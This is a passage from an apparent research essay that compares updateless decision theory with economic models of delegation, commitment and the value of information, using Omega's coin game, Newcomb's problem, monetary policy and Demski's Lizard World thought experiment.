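| Always pay | $450 | −$500 | $260 |
| Pay only in ordinary months | $450 | $0 | $360 |

An earlier self faces the saver's trade-off if it must rely on an updateful later self and cannot verify the month. Leaving the choice free yields $0, because the later self always refuses. Forcing payment in every month yields $260, which is better but still $100 less than the best policy.

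An ideal updateless agent gets the full $360 because it can commit as fully as it wants and still use all the information it gets. Its policy specifies what to do in each kind of month, and the agent follows it once it sees the month. No later self with different aims has to report the month truthfully, so the policy doesn't need to satisfy the constraint that made the saver's menu expensive.

A biased later self can sometimes do equally well. It would pay in ordinary months if λ were above 0.1, but in urgent months only if λ were above 2, so any λ between 0.1 and 1 leads to the best policy under free choice. The biased saver also did equally well when there were two well-separated needs and the temptation was weak, although self-0 still had to restrict the menu.

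Demski and colleagues prove a related result about agents that can modify themselves, for example by rewriting their own code so that they must pay Omega. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the outward behavior it produces. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy then produces the same behavior without it and has the same value. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once therefore never strictly prefers to bind itself. The proof would fail in an unfair world that rewarded self-modification for its own sake.

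### When free information can hurt

Information is useful to the ideal updateless agent, as a well-known theorem about ordinary decisions would lead us to expect. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that an agent who maximizes expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by making a free observation before it chooses. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

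The proof is short. Let g(a, k) be the part of act a's expected value that comes from the worlds in which the observation turns out to be k. An agent that chooses now gets the largest value of

Σ g(a, k), summed over all observations k,

that any single act can give. An agent that looks first can choose a different act for each k, and so gets the sum of the largest values of g(a, k). It could still choose the same act every time, so the second total cannot be smaller. It is larger unless some single act is best after every observation.

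Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with an even-money bet of $1 on a horse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the horse has a 0.5 chance of winning, and that a free tip will move that chance to either 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. Without the tip, the bet has an expected value of zero. With the tip, the agent bets only after good news, when the bet has an expected value of $0.60, so the expected value of listening to the tip is $0.30.

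Skyrms states the proof's assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. The agent must know that it will update by conditioning on what it sees and then choose the best act by its new beliefs. The observation must also not change anything that matters to the outcome. Skyrms illustrates a failure of this second condition with a comedy scene in which a man lights a match to check that it is dry, and so has no match when he needs one.

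The proof assumes that the payoff on tails is a number g(a, tails) that depends only on what the agent does on tails. This premise fails in Omega's game, because the tails payoff depends on Omega's forecast of what the agent would do on heads. If an updateful agent can commit before the toss to paying on heads, its expected value is $450. If it waits to see the coin, it will refuse on heads, and Omega's forecast will take this into account. Refusing saves the agent $100 on heads but loses it $1,000 on tails, so waiting to see the coin lowers its expected value by $450, even though the observation itself is free.

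Skyrms describes a related failure in Newcomb's problem. An agent may take only an opaque box or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one. Evidential decision theory values an act by what the agent should expect given that it performs the act, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. If the agent can look into the opaque box first, the theory will then recommend taking both boxes whatever the agent sees, and being someone who takes both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. The evidential agent therefore refuses to look. If the predictor is right 60 percent of the time, a figure chosen for illustration, taking one box without looking is worth an average of $600,000, while looking and taking both is worth an average of $401,000.

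Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds in causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks first, and looking cannot change what the predictor has already put in them. This result doesn't protect the causal agent in Omega's game, because there the forecast can come after the agent has given up its chance to decide early.

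The theorem can also fail because of an agent's preferences, even with no predictor. Ahmed and Salow use a lottery over the numbers 1 to 100. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble that pays nothing on 1, $5 million on 2 to 11 and $1 million on 12 to 100. The same people often prefer a gamble that pays $5 million on 2 to 11 over one that pays $1 million on 1 to 11, where both pay nothing otherwise. If they learn that the number is at most 11, the two choices become identical, so whatever they pick goes against their earlier preference in at least one of them. So they may reasonably prefer not to learn this. These people care about how outcomes vary across branches, so the value of their plan doesn't split into a separate term for each branch. An updateless agent maximizes expected value, so it has no bias of this kind.

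Ahmed and Salow propose a safer principle, Conditionality, under which it never hurts to be able to make an act depend on the answer to a question. If an agent can bet on heads or tails, and can let the bet depend on whether it rains, it has four options instead of two. Two of the four ignore the rain and are the same as the original bets, so the best of the four cannot be worse than the best of the original two. This requires only that the agent can rank its options consistently.

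An observation lets an ideal updateless agent make its actions conditional on what it sees. Seeing more adds policies and removes none, because the agent can always choose a policy that ignores the observation. This holds as long as other parties respond to what the agent would do, not to the fact that it has looked.

*What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies how much such added information can be worth to a lone decision-maker who picks a whole strategy in advance. For a fixed structure of choices and chances, it takes the largest ratio, across all nonnegative payoffs, of the value with the information to the value without it. If good and bad used cars are equally common and a buyer can't tell them apart, having the car inspected can at most double the buyer's expected payoff. Information never lowers the value for a lone decision-maker, but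 in two-player games better memory can make a player worse off. Omega follows a fixed rule and has no goals, so a game with Omega still has only one decision-maker, whereas an opponent with its own goals would make it a two-player game.

*Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) models a person who decides how much to consume of a good that affects their future welfare. The person doesn't know how large the effect is but can learn about it for free. If the person is biased, in that their preferences change over time, and cannot commit to future choices, they may stop learning before they know the answer so that their later selves act on limited information. According to the abstract, outcomes with this ignorance Pareto dominate the one with complete learning, so the selves do not gain at one another's expense. An updateful agent that expects to meet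 Omega has the same kind of reason to avoid seeing the coin, while an updateless agent can look at it and still pay.

### When the policy is too large to write down

The trade-off disappears only for an agent that can compare complete policies before it learns anything. Demski and colleagues regard their own result about self-modification as unsatisfying because the agent makes one enormous calculation at the start, leaving it no later decisions to trust. Real agents have to do new thinking when they reach a situation, and they usually cannot predict beforehand what that thinking will produce.

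Demski and colleagues therefore also prove that an agent choosing one act at a time has no reason to modify itself, even if it knows only that its later acts will come from the same decision rule. But the proof needs strong assumptions. The agent must avoid the coordination failures found in Dai's first version, and each self-modification may change only one later act. The agent must also estimate the value of its best later act before it knows what that act is, and the estimate must not be too low. They compare this to a chess player who knows how good the next move will be without knowing the move.

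Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, explains why logical uncertainty makes the problem especially hard. In simple models, an updateless agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only by observation. It is already as capable as it will ever be, so it can choose a policy for its later selves to follow without further thought. An agent that also learns logic becomes more capable over time. Its earlier self cannot hold a policy that covers every logical fact it might discover, so it must instead choose a complicated program to run later, which hands control to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant groups this with the general problem of how a limited agent can get a more capable one to act on its behalf.

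Demski and colleagues explain that when an agent learns by thinking, what it learns may consist of changes throughout its beliefs, so a policy has to specify what the agent does in each complete state of belief. A reasoner of the kind described in *Logical Induction* assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences at a time, and a sentence listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any it has yet considered. The reasoner therefore has no probability for the events its policy must cover. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat that gives such sentences probabilities, but further problems remain.

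Like the saver, the limited agent lacks information, but for a different reason. Self-0 can list every possible need and write an instruction for each, but cannot check which need is real, whereas the limited agent cannot write such a list. This does no harm if the later self still wants what the earlier self wanted, because the earlier self can then leave every decision to it, as self-0 does when β is 1. The trade-off returns when the later self knows more and also ignores branches that its new knowledge has ruled out.

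Soto describes this as a conflict between learning and strategic advantage. Suppose an agent may one day play Omega's game with the trillionth digit of pi in place of the coin. If it learns whether the digit is even and lets this guide its choice, it loses the benefit of coordinating with the self it would have been had the answer been different. But knowing the digit may be useful for something else.

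A constructed example with Nesov's stakes illustrates the size of the conflict for an agent whose later self will act on whatever it learns. Staying ignorant and paying is worth $4,950 if the game takes place. If the digit is worth $20 for other purposes, the agent should compute it only when the chance of meeting Omega is below 20/4,950, or about 0.4 percent. An ideal updateless agent would compute the digit, collect the $20, and still pay if Omega asked.

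Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work on a related theory prompted Dai's proposal, has objected to the suggestion that updateless agents might be afraid to learn. In Yudkowsky's view, updateless choice protects an agent from being harmed by information. The agent responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to remain ignorant. Yudkowsky allows an exception if another party punishes the agent merely for knowing something, a case that the fairness assumption of Demski and colleagues rules out.

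Soto agrees that an updateless agent can take in any information and may well choose a policy that responds to it. The disagreement is about how the agent decides which acts should depend on which facts. It has to decide this from its prior, before it knows whether the dependence will help. Making its acts depend on more facts lets the agent respond well to circumstances, but can also let others exploit it. Soto sees no rule for making this choice that works for every prior, and agents with different priors may choose policies that work badly together. This danger is greatest if the agents hurry to commit before learning about each other.

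Yudkowsky's claim is correct for an agent that can evaluate every policy, meaning every way of making its acts depend on what it learns, because Conditionality then applies. Soto is concerned with agents that must choose among these policies with poor or incomplete beliefs. Such an agent cannot avoid this problem by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which facts to use. If that decision depends on the facts, the agent has already updated on them; otherwise, it could have decided before learning anything.

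Soto describes a case in which a limited agent could benefit from both knowledge and ignorance. If it knew that the digit of pi would be useful only when a quiz-show host asked for it, it could plan to compute the digit then, answer, and forget it. If it knew instead that ignorance would help only in Omega's game, it could commit to paying there and use the digit everywhere else. Both plans require the agent to foresee where a piece of knowledge will matter, which it usually cannot do.

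## Do the economic rules for how much freedom to leave carry over?

An agent that cannot foresee where each piece of knowledge will matter can still make a cruder plan, by letting its later self act on some kinds of information but not others. This is a delegation problem in which the earlier self is the principal, the later self is the agent, and the delegation set consists of kinds of information instead of spending levels. If the later self is updateful about everything it may act on, then allowing it to use a kind of information brings both an information gain, because its acts fit the circumstances better, and a strategic loss, because it ignores cross-branch payoffs.

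### Small cross-branch payoffs make freedom cheap

The ally principle, which links a smaller bias to wider discretion, survives in outline. Split the ex ante value of a policy π into two parts,

V(π) = D(π) + s × C(π),

where D collects the payoffs that depend only on what the agent does in the same branch, C collects the cross-branch payoffs, and s sets their size. A later self with complete freedom follows the policy π_D that maximizes D. No other policy has a higher D, so leaving the later self free can cost at most s times the gap between the highest possible C and C(π_D). The loss is zero when s is zero. It never falls as s rises, because only policies with a higher C can beat π_D, and a larger s adds to their lead.

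*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, a LessWrong post that adapts updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power, reaches a similar conclusion. If the agent expects problems like Omega's to be rare and sets a limited budget for acting on them, it will probably choose its actions by their ordinary effects.

If the kinds of information don't interact, the agent should admit each kind whose gain exceeds s times its loss, so a smaller s can only add freedoms. If they overlap, a smaller s can also remove a freedom. In a constructed example, one kind has a gain of 10 and a loss of 4, another has a gain of 12 and a loss of 8, and having both is worth no more than having the second. At s = 1 the agent should admit only the first, for a net value of 6. At s = 0.25 it should admit only the second, for a net value of 10. The smaller bias makes the earlier self better off, but it replaces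 one freedom with another instead of adding one.

### A cap needs a line

The saver's floor and the expert's cap work because choices and the circumstances behind them can be ordered on one scale. A self-1 with a greater need always wants to spend more, so ruling out the highest spending levels restrains exactly the types that would overspend most.

*Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) at first suggests that such rules should carry over to information. It proves that restricting an agent's options and restricting its information are equivalent problems. Any problem of one kind can be turned into one of the other kind, where each restriction has a counterpart that gives the principal the same expected payoff, up to a change of scale. For example, a cap on options corresponds to a rule that reveals the state exactly if it is below some threshold, and otherwise reveals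 only that it is above the threshold.

However, their construction changes the payoffs and swaps the roles of options and states. With the same payoffs, the two restrictions produce different behavior. Suppose an agent wants to match a state that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If it learns only whether the state is above 1/3, it chooses 2/3 when the state is above 1/3 and 1/6 otherwise. If it sees the exact state but may choose only 1/6 or 2/3, it switches from 1/6 to 2/3 at 5/12. The equivalence also requires that states and decisions lie on a line and that higher states make higher decisions more attractive.

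Kinds of information have no such order. Soto arranges the possible commitments in a lattice, an ordering in which some elements cannot be compared, but any two have a nearest common element above them and another below them. With three facts p, q and r, there are eight commitments, from acting on all of them to acting on none. Ignoring only p is less updateless than ignoring both p and q, but it cannot be ranked against ignoring only q.

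Real agents face a more complicated lattice than this. There are infinitely many facts, so the agent has to adopt a program that sorts them, without knowing how it will sort most of them. Facts also depend on each other. If p and q together reveal r, a rule against learning r achieves little when the agent may still learn p and q.

A constructed example shows how this affects simple thresholds. Omega will play a game that depends on a digit of pi, and a second predictor will play a smaller game that depends on the level of a river. No game depends on the weather. If the later self is allowed to act on a fact elsewhere, it cannot avoid using that fact in a game.

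| Kind of information | Information gain | Strategic loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Digit of pi | 5 | 50 | −45 |
| River level | 30 | 25 | 5 |

The best rule lets the agent use the weather and the river level, for a total of 25. An ideal updateless agent would get 55, because it could keep its commitments in both games and still use all three facts elsewhere.

With these numbers, a cut-off that admits any information worth more than 10 happens to give the best rule. If the loss from the river level rises to 35, the agent should admit only the weather, for a total of 20. But the river level still has the highest information value, so every cut-off that admits the weather also admits the river level. The highest total possible with a cut-off is now 15.

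Limiting the strategic loss has the same weakness. If the digit's loss in the original table falls to 10 and nothing else changes, the best rule stays the same and is still worth 25. But a limit high enough to admit the river level also admits the digit, which reduces the total to 20. Ranking the facts by net value does work here, but the agent must estimate both numbers for every kind of information, so the threshold doesn't save it any thinking.

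*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) similarly shows that improving an agent's signal from barely to moderately informative can lower the principal's payoff from delegating. A principal that can also decline to delegate never loses from the improvement. An earlier self has this protection only if it can refuse each kind of information separately.

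### When one permission changes the cost of another

The net values of individual facts stop being a reliable guide once the losses interact. For example, the original table could include a third predictor whose game is worth 15 and is spoiled only if the later self acts on both the weather and the river level. Admitting both facts would then lose 40 and have a net value of 10, less than the 20 from admitting the weather alone, even though each fact still has a positive net value by itself.

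Losses can also overlap. Suppose acting on either of two facts gains an agent 20 but loses it the same game, worth 30. Acting on one fact alone has a net value of −10, but acting on both has a net value of 10, because the agent loses the game only once. An agent that tests facts one at a time would reject both. To be sure of finding the best rule, it has to compare whole sets of facts, and twenty facts form more than a million sets.

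Gains interact in the same way. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the example of two random bits when the question is whether they differ. One bit is worthless without the other. If the two bits are copies of each other and the question is what their value is, the second adds nothing to the first. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) describes pairs of signals that overlap for one decision and complement each other for another, depending on which question has the larger payoff. So the agent can't tell whether two facts overlap until it knows what it will use them for.

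Interaction between decisions can also help the principal. In *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, Kleiner (2022) studies an agent who makes two unrelated decisions and wants each to be higher than the principal does by the same amount. In the uniform example, once the bias reaches one half, a principal who must treat the decisions separately should allow no choice. A principal who can link them can fix their sum and let the agent choose the difference. The bias pushes both decisions up equally, so a fixed sum blocks it, while the agent can still use what it knows about which decision should be higher. The principal's average squared loss, added up over the two decisions, is then 1/12 whatever the bias, compared with 1/6 when the principal fixes both. With a smaller bias, the best set of options has a curved edge, rather than the straight edges that a pair of caps would give.

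An earlier self could apply the same idea by setting a budget for refusals. In the monthly version of Omega's game, one month in five is urgent, free choice is worth $0, forced payment $260 and the best policy $360. Suppose the earlier self enforces a limit of one refusal for every five requests. The later self would like to refuse every time, but if it cares about future months, it will keep its refusals for urgent months, when each saves $2,000 instead of $100. Over a long run of games, the average should approach $360, and no one has to verify which months were urgent. Nesov's original game happens only once, so there are no other games to link it with.

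A budget like this depends on a trustworthy prior, since the earlier self must know that about a fifth of months are urgent. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) studies a principal who doesn't know how the states are distributed. It finds that the robust choice is to treat decisions separately when each party's ideal action depends on the state in the same way for every decision. Without a prior, even a single decision on a single scale may need something other than a cap. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), the principal minimizes its largest regret across all states. Its best rule is to draw the delegation set at random, with a gap between a default action and an interval of higher actions.

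### Fining the later self

In the savings model, self-0 sometimes burns money to keep one type of self-1 from choosing a combination of spending and saving meant for another type. An ideal updateless agent doesn't need to do this, just as it doesn't need to bind itself, because the same policy would produce the same behavior without burning money.

A limited agent can gain from a fine on heads, even though its two selves share a utility function, because heads is the only branch that the later self still counts.

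Take the monthly game again, and suppose the earlier self arranges to burn F dollars whenever the later self refuses Omega. If F is between $100 and $2,000, the later self pays Omega in ordinary months, and in urgent months it refuses and accepts the fine. Heads and an urgent month coincide one time in ten, so the arrangement is worth

$360 − 0.1 × F.

With a fine just over $100, this comes to about $350, which is $90 more than forced payment and only $10 less than the best policy. Money burning therefore has a counterpart here. As in the savings model, the reason is that the earlier self cannot verify the later self's need.

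The best fine is the smallest one that works. Ozbek (2026) finds the same pattern in *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management*, where a principal can pay to shift the tastes of an agent with two possible acts. The principal should spend either nothing or just enough to change the act. Ozbek's principal can choose how much to spend after seeing what the agent believes, which is never worse than choosing beforehand, but the earlier self has to set its fine in advance.

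A fine is still a wasteful substitute for a later self that cares about other branches. A later self that gave the tails branch between 0.1 and 1 times its prior weight earned the full $360 without burning any money. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* describes a similar design, which adds an act's effects on other branches to its ordinary effects. The agent can therefore break an old promise when far more is at stake than its earlier self expected.

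Kleiner notes that lotteries over actions can work much like money burning. They deter the agent in that model because it dislikes risk. A later self that values every dollar equally would not mind a lottery with the same average, so the lottery would not deter it.

### Later selves with different beliefs

In most delegation models, the principal and the agent have different aims. An updateless agent's two selves have the same utility function but different beliefs, so models of disagreement about facts fit it better.

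Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, who write about delegating decisions to AI systems, start from such a model. They report an earlier theorem that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent with the same payoffs exactly when it totally trusts the agent's beliefs. Total trust means that for every quantity X and every number t,

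E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t,

where E is the principal's own expectation.

An earlier self totally trusts a later self that will condition correctly on true observations. Yet leaving that later self free in Omega's game costs $450. The later self meets the theorem's condition on beliefs, but the theorem still doesn't cover the game. Like Good's theorem about free information, it assumes that each option has a fixed payoff in each state, and the game doesn't satisfy that assumption.

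Trust can also be partial. Herrmann and colleagues describe a principal who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain and consults an agent who will put the chance at either 60 or 40 percent. The principal considers the agent far too cautious, and takes 60 percent to mean that it will certainly rain and 40 percent to mean that it certainly won't. For any bet on rain at a price the principal doesn't know yet, delegating is at least as good as choosing alone, even though the agent will turn down some bets that the principal would accept on hearing 60 percent. An earlier self could similarly hand over classes of decisions that no predictor responds to.

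*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* states a more general condition for leaving a decision until later. For each act, the value of choosing it now must be no greater than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to it. The condition fails if an opponent can see present commitments but cannot forecast later choices, or if the later self will predictably misjudge its acts.

*Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) bears on whether the earlier self might gain by giving its later self wrong beliefs. In its model, an organization chooses how an employee will interpret private information, while both agree on how common each state and each signal is. A well-calibrated employee is best if and only if the expected conflict of interest is the same after every signal. If the two have the same preferences, distorted beliefs can only do harm.

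Without cross-branch payoffs, the later self fits that last case, and the earlier self should want it to be well calibrated. In Omega's game, the conflict appears only on heads, and there a mistaken belief can help. A later self that has seen heads but still gives tails a probability above 1/11 would pay. But the false belief would lose it money elsewhere, because it would refuse to stake more than about $10 to win $1 by betting on heads, even though it has already seen the coin land that way.

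Disagreement can also help by encouraging an agent to learn. In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) study a principal and an agent who both want the act that matches the state but start from different priors. The agent can learn about the state but bears the cost alone. Suppose the right act is worth 1, learning costs 0.2, and the principal is 90 percent sure which act is right. An agent who agrees with the principal expects to gain only 0.1 from learning, so doesn't learn. An agent who thinks the two acts are equally likely to be right expects to gain 0.5, so learns the answer and always chooses correctly.

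In the main model, the agent can choose how much to learn about each state, and a very uncertain agent investigates in ways the principal finds unhelpful. The best agent leans the same way as the principal, but less strongly. Its odds are the square root of the principal's odds, so a principal with a prior of 0.7 should choose an agent with a prior of about 0.6. The cost of learning does not affect this rule.

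The assumption about costs usually doesn't hold for a later self. If thinking uses time or money that both selves value, the earlier self already counts the cost, and a later self with the same prior will learn exactly as much as it should. The result could still apply to someone who dislikes studying only while doing it. The two selves also disagree for a different reason. Ilinov and colleagues compare agents who disagree before learning anything, whereas an updateful later self starts from the earlier self's prior and departs from it only because of what it has seen.

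A principal can also encourage learning by removing the option that an uninformed agent would want most. In Ball and Gao's model, the best set of permitted decisions may even include one that both parties consider too high in every state, because the agent investigates more when it could use that decision in a very high state. The model assumes a known distribution of states, decisions on one scale, and effort that the principal cannot see. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) says that an earlier result of this kind, by Dezső Szalay, also depends on knowing the agent's prior and exactly how it learns. Ilinov and colleagues find that restricting options never helps in their model, because the obvious option to ban is also the one most likely to be right.

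An earlier self can sometimes do without such incentives. It can order a calculation of a fixed length, so that effort is no longer hidden, though it may be unable to judge how well a more capable later self used the time. These models are also designed for an agent that would learn too little, whereas the later self that may meet Omega risks learning too much. A rule that made it more eager to compute the digit of pi would leave it worse off.

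## Which prior should a policy be judged from?

In nearly all the economic results so far, a plan is judged by one probability distribution. In the savings model this is F, the distribution of the need θ, and both selves know F. The best plan depends heavily on F. In the constructed example with needs spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and β = 0.8, self-1 had to save at least 44.4 percent of its income. If self-0 hears a forecast before setting the floor, and the forecast is that the need will lie between 0.5 and 1, the same equation gives a threshold of 0.667 and the floor rises to 54.5 percent.

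Self-0 should use the forecast. It loses nothing by dropping its older beliefs, because no one has acted on a guess about the floor it would have set without the news. An updateless agent may lose a great deal by dropping its older beliefs. It needs an evaluation prior, but its definition doesn't specify which of its many past states of belief to use.

### How much evidence to count

For one kind of agent the question has a tidy form. Suppose the agent is a coherent Bayesian with a complete prior P, which covers every event it will ever consider, and suppose it learns only by conditioning. After evidence E, its probability for any event A is

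P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

Each of the agent's belief states is then P conditioned on some body of evidence E, so choosing an evaluation prior amounts to choosing E. Paying is worth $450 if E leaves out Omega's coin toss and −$100 if E includes it.

The policy can respond to evidence left out of E, so if payoffs in one branch don't depend on what the agent does in another, every choice of E leads to the same acts in the situations the agent reaches. The choice of E matters only because it determines which ruled-out branches still count in judging the policy.

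This form fails under logical uncertainty, because a coherent Bayesian is certain whether a particular number is prime, whatever E we choose. In a short note, *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Abram Demski, who also co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, asks how many primality tests an agent should run before deciding whether to pay an Omega whose game depends on a large number being prime.

For example, suppose Omega names a composite number of about 100 digits and asks the agent for $100. If the number had been prime, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid for a composite number. About one in 230 numbers of this size is prime. The agent is too limited to plan for every possible test result, so it compares only paying and refusing.

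| What the agent has worked out | Probability that the number is prime | Expected value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only its size | 0.43% | −$56 |
| It is odd | 0.87% | −$12 |
| It is odd and not a multiple of 3 | 1.30% | +$32 |
| It is composite | 0 | −$100 |

The better choice changes from refusing to paying and back to refusing as the agent thinks, although the number stays the same. Demski wants an agent ignorant enough of logic to pay Omega, but not so ignorant that it misunderstands the game and acts at random. Demski sees no natural line between the two. The earliest beliefs of a reasoner like the one in *Logical Induction* can also be very poor, so they are a bad basis for choosing a policy.

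Besides being suitably uncertain about the number, the evaluation prior has to cover how Omega picks its questions. A commenter on the note imagines an Omega that searches for complicated false statements and offers its game only on those. This Omega always collects and never pays out, so an agent that treats each statement as an even bet will lose every time.

### Standpoints in economics

Economists have also debated the standpoint from which to judge a policy, mainly where its success depends on what people expected earlier. *Optimal Monetary Stabilization Policy* (Woodford 2010) considers a central bank that dislikes inflation but would like output to be above its normal level. Firms, which play the role of a predictor, set today's prices partly by the inflation they expect tomorrow, so a promise of low inflation helps restrain prices before the bank has to keep it. When tomorrow comes,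 those expectations have already been formed, and the bank would rather inflate.

The table applies Woodford's formulas to a constructed case without any shocks, with numbers chosen so that the figures come out simply.

| How the bank chooses | Inflation in period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afresh in every period | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Once, in period 0 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
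| From a timeless perspective | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A bank that commits in period 0 still begins with a burst of inflation, because it takes the expectations formed before period 0 as given. If it could choose again in period 1, it would want 2 percent then too, instead of the 1 percent it had promised. Woodford's timeless perspective removes the special first period by having the bank follow the policy it would have been willing to commit to at some indeterminate point in the past, when that policy could still have influenced all the relevant expectations.

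Woodford also considers what the bank should do when it discovers that its model of the economy is wrong. It can't be bound forever to a policy based on a mistake. But if it takes past expectations as given at each revision, every revision brings a new burst of inflation, and because new data arrive all the time, the bank always has an excuse to revise. Woodford's solution is for the bank to choose a new timeless policy at each revision. The bank can then use new evidence about the economy without exploiting the fact that past expectations can no longer change.

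Of the economic proposals considered here, this one comes closest to describing an agent that learns about the world while remaining updateless toward a predictor. By analogy, an agent that discovered Omega's coin was weighted could re-evaluate its policies with the corrected odds, but would not re-evaluate them after seeing the coin land.

Economists have not settled on the timeless perspective. Dennis (2001), in *Pre-commitment, the Timeless Perspective, and Policymaking from Behind a Veil of Uncertainty*, shows that several policies can qualify as timelessly optimal, and that a timelessly optimal policy may do worse than one chosen afresh each period. *Optimal Monetary Policy Rules from a Timeless Perspective* finds that other timeless policies may dominate Woodford's, and derives them by averaging over all the conditions the central bank might face instead of starting from present conditions.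 Brendon and Ellison (2012), in *Dynamic Rawlsian Policy*, have policymakers choose a policy without knowing when it will take effect.

*Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) shows that the date of evaluation can matter within the savings model itself. In the paper, a government privately learns each period whether its need to spend is low or high, and is then tempted to overspend. It could choose one rule at the beginning for all time, which the paper calls the ex ante optimal rule. It could instead choose a rule anew each period, before learning that period's need and expecting later governments to do the same, which gives the sequentially optimal rule. The two rules are the same if each period's need is independent of the one before, but differ if needs persist.

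They differ because a rule chosen at the beginning can use the next period's spending limits to influence what a government does now. A government with a low need to spend is tempted to claim a high one. The ex ante optimal rule discourages this by allowing too much spending in the period after any claim of high need. Lax limits do little harm to a government that told the truth, since its need will probably stay high, but they do more harm to one that lied, because its need will probably still be low.

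In a constructed example, needs are either 0.5 or 1.5, with a 75 percent chance of staying the same from one period to the next. There are three periods, values are logarithmic and there is no discounting. Temptation is strong enough that the rule for the second period fixes a single savings rate. After a claim of high need, the best rate for a truthful government is 47.4 percent. Lowering it to 45 percent reduces a truthful government's value by 0.0027 units and a lying government's by 0.0119, more than four times as much. But once the second period arrives, the lower rate can no longer deter a false claim, and the government would prefer to go back to 47.4 percent.

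Over a long horizon, the ex ante optimal rule can force a government into the largest debt it can carry, even when the government's prior is exactly right.

The government in this model knows at every date how likely needs are to persist. Its earlier and later selves differ only in how many needs they have seen, so they disagree only about how much evidence to count, not about the underlying probabilities. Woodford's bank can change its model, but it judges each new policy by its current model. Neither approach covers what an agent should do if its starting probabilities were unreasonable and a predictor has already acted on the policy they imply.

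### Endless payments and Lizard World

Demski takes up this problem in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*. In one of its thought experiments, Omega tosses a coin, the agent loses, and Omega asks for $100. Omega then returns every week forever to ask for another $100 because of the same toss. Had the agent won, Omega would have given it $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would pay after losing. Judged from before the toss, paying has an expected value of $4,950 each week, the same as if Omega asked only once. An updateless agent therefore keeps paying. After ten years it has paid $52,000 because of rewards it would have received only if it had won the toss.

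Demski expects many readers who would pay once to feel foolish paying in the hundredth week, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Wei Dai replied that paying in the repeated game seemed fine, and another commenter compared the game to a single request for a recurring payment. Demski later accepted that the example mostly persuades people who already agree.

A stronger argument starts from how people apply decision theories. They take the agent's prior to be the probabilities stated in the problem, as if the agent had known Omega's rules from the start. A real agent would have to learn that it was facing Omega. To learn about a wide range of worlds, it needs a broad prior that gives some probability to very strange ones.

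One of these could be Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updateful behavior for its own sake. They richly reward any visitor whose policy is to act updatefully everywhere else, including on Earth. In Demski's version, the agent's prior gives a 50 percent chance of ending up there.

Lizard World can be much less likely and still lead the agent to refuse, if the lizards' reward is large enough. In a constructed example, the prior gives Lizard World a probability of 0.01 and Earth, where Omega plays its usual game, a probability of 0.99. Paying Omega has an expected gain of 0.99 × $450 = $445.50, and refusing has an expected gain of 0.01 × R, where R is the lizards' reward. The agent therefore refuses if R is more than $44,550. If Lizard World had a probability of one in a million, R would have to exceed about $450 million, so a limit on how much the agent can value any outcome would keep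 the least likely worlds from changing its policy.

An updateful agent would stop caring about the lizards once it found out that it was on Earth, but an updateless agent keeps them at their original weight. It paid Omega for the same reason, but here the result is that it gives weight to a world that few people would want to take seriously.

Dai objected that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem. A Bayesian who gives a high prior probability to a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples might never eat one. In both cases, the natural remedy seems to be a reasonable prior. Demski answered that the updateless agent is worse off. Evidence can make a Bayesian less confident in the god, and a teacher can correct its estimates of its actions' value. Neither reduces the lizards' influence on an updateless agent, because that influence depends only on their prior probability.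 Strange worlds that reward an action could also offset others that punish it, but nothing guarantees that they balance exactly.

### Letting old branches go

Demski states two conditions that would stop strange worlds from controlling an agent forever. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and P₁, P₂ and so on the results of updating it on each successive observation. One condition, learning-UDT, requires that for every n there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best according to Pₙ. So the original prior must eventually agree with the later ones about what to do.

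The other condition, eventual learning, moves the evaluation prior forward. At time t the agent chooses its policy using P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit but may lag far behind t. In a hypothetical case, the agent always judges from what it knew 52 weeks earlier. If Omega returns every week to collect on the same coin toss, the agent pays for 52 weeks, $5,200 in total, and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent pays every time, because the prior it uses never includes the result of the current toss. The lizards stop affecting its choice of policy once it has known for a year that it is on Earth. Eventual learning doesn't settle how long the delay should be.

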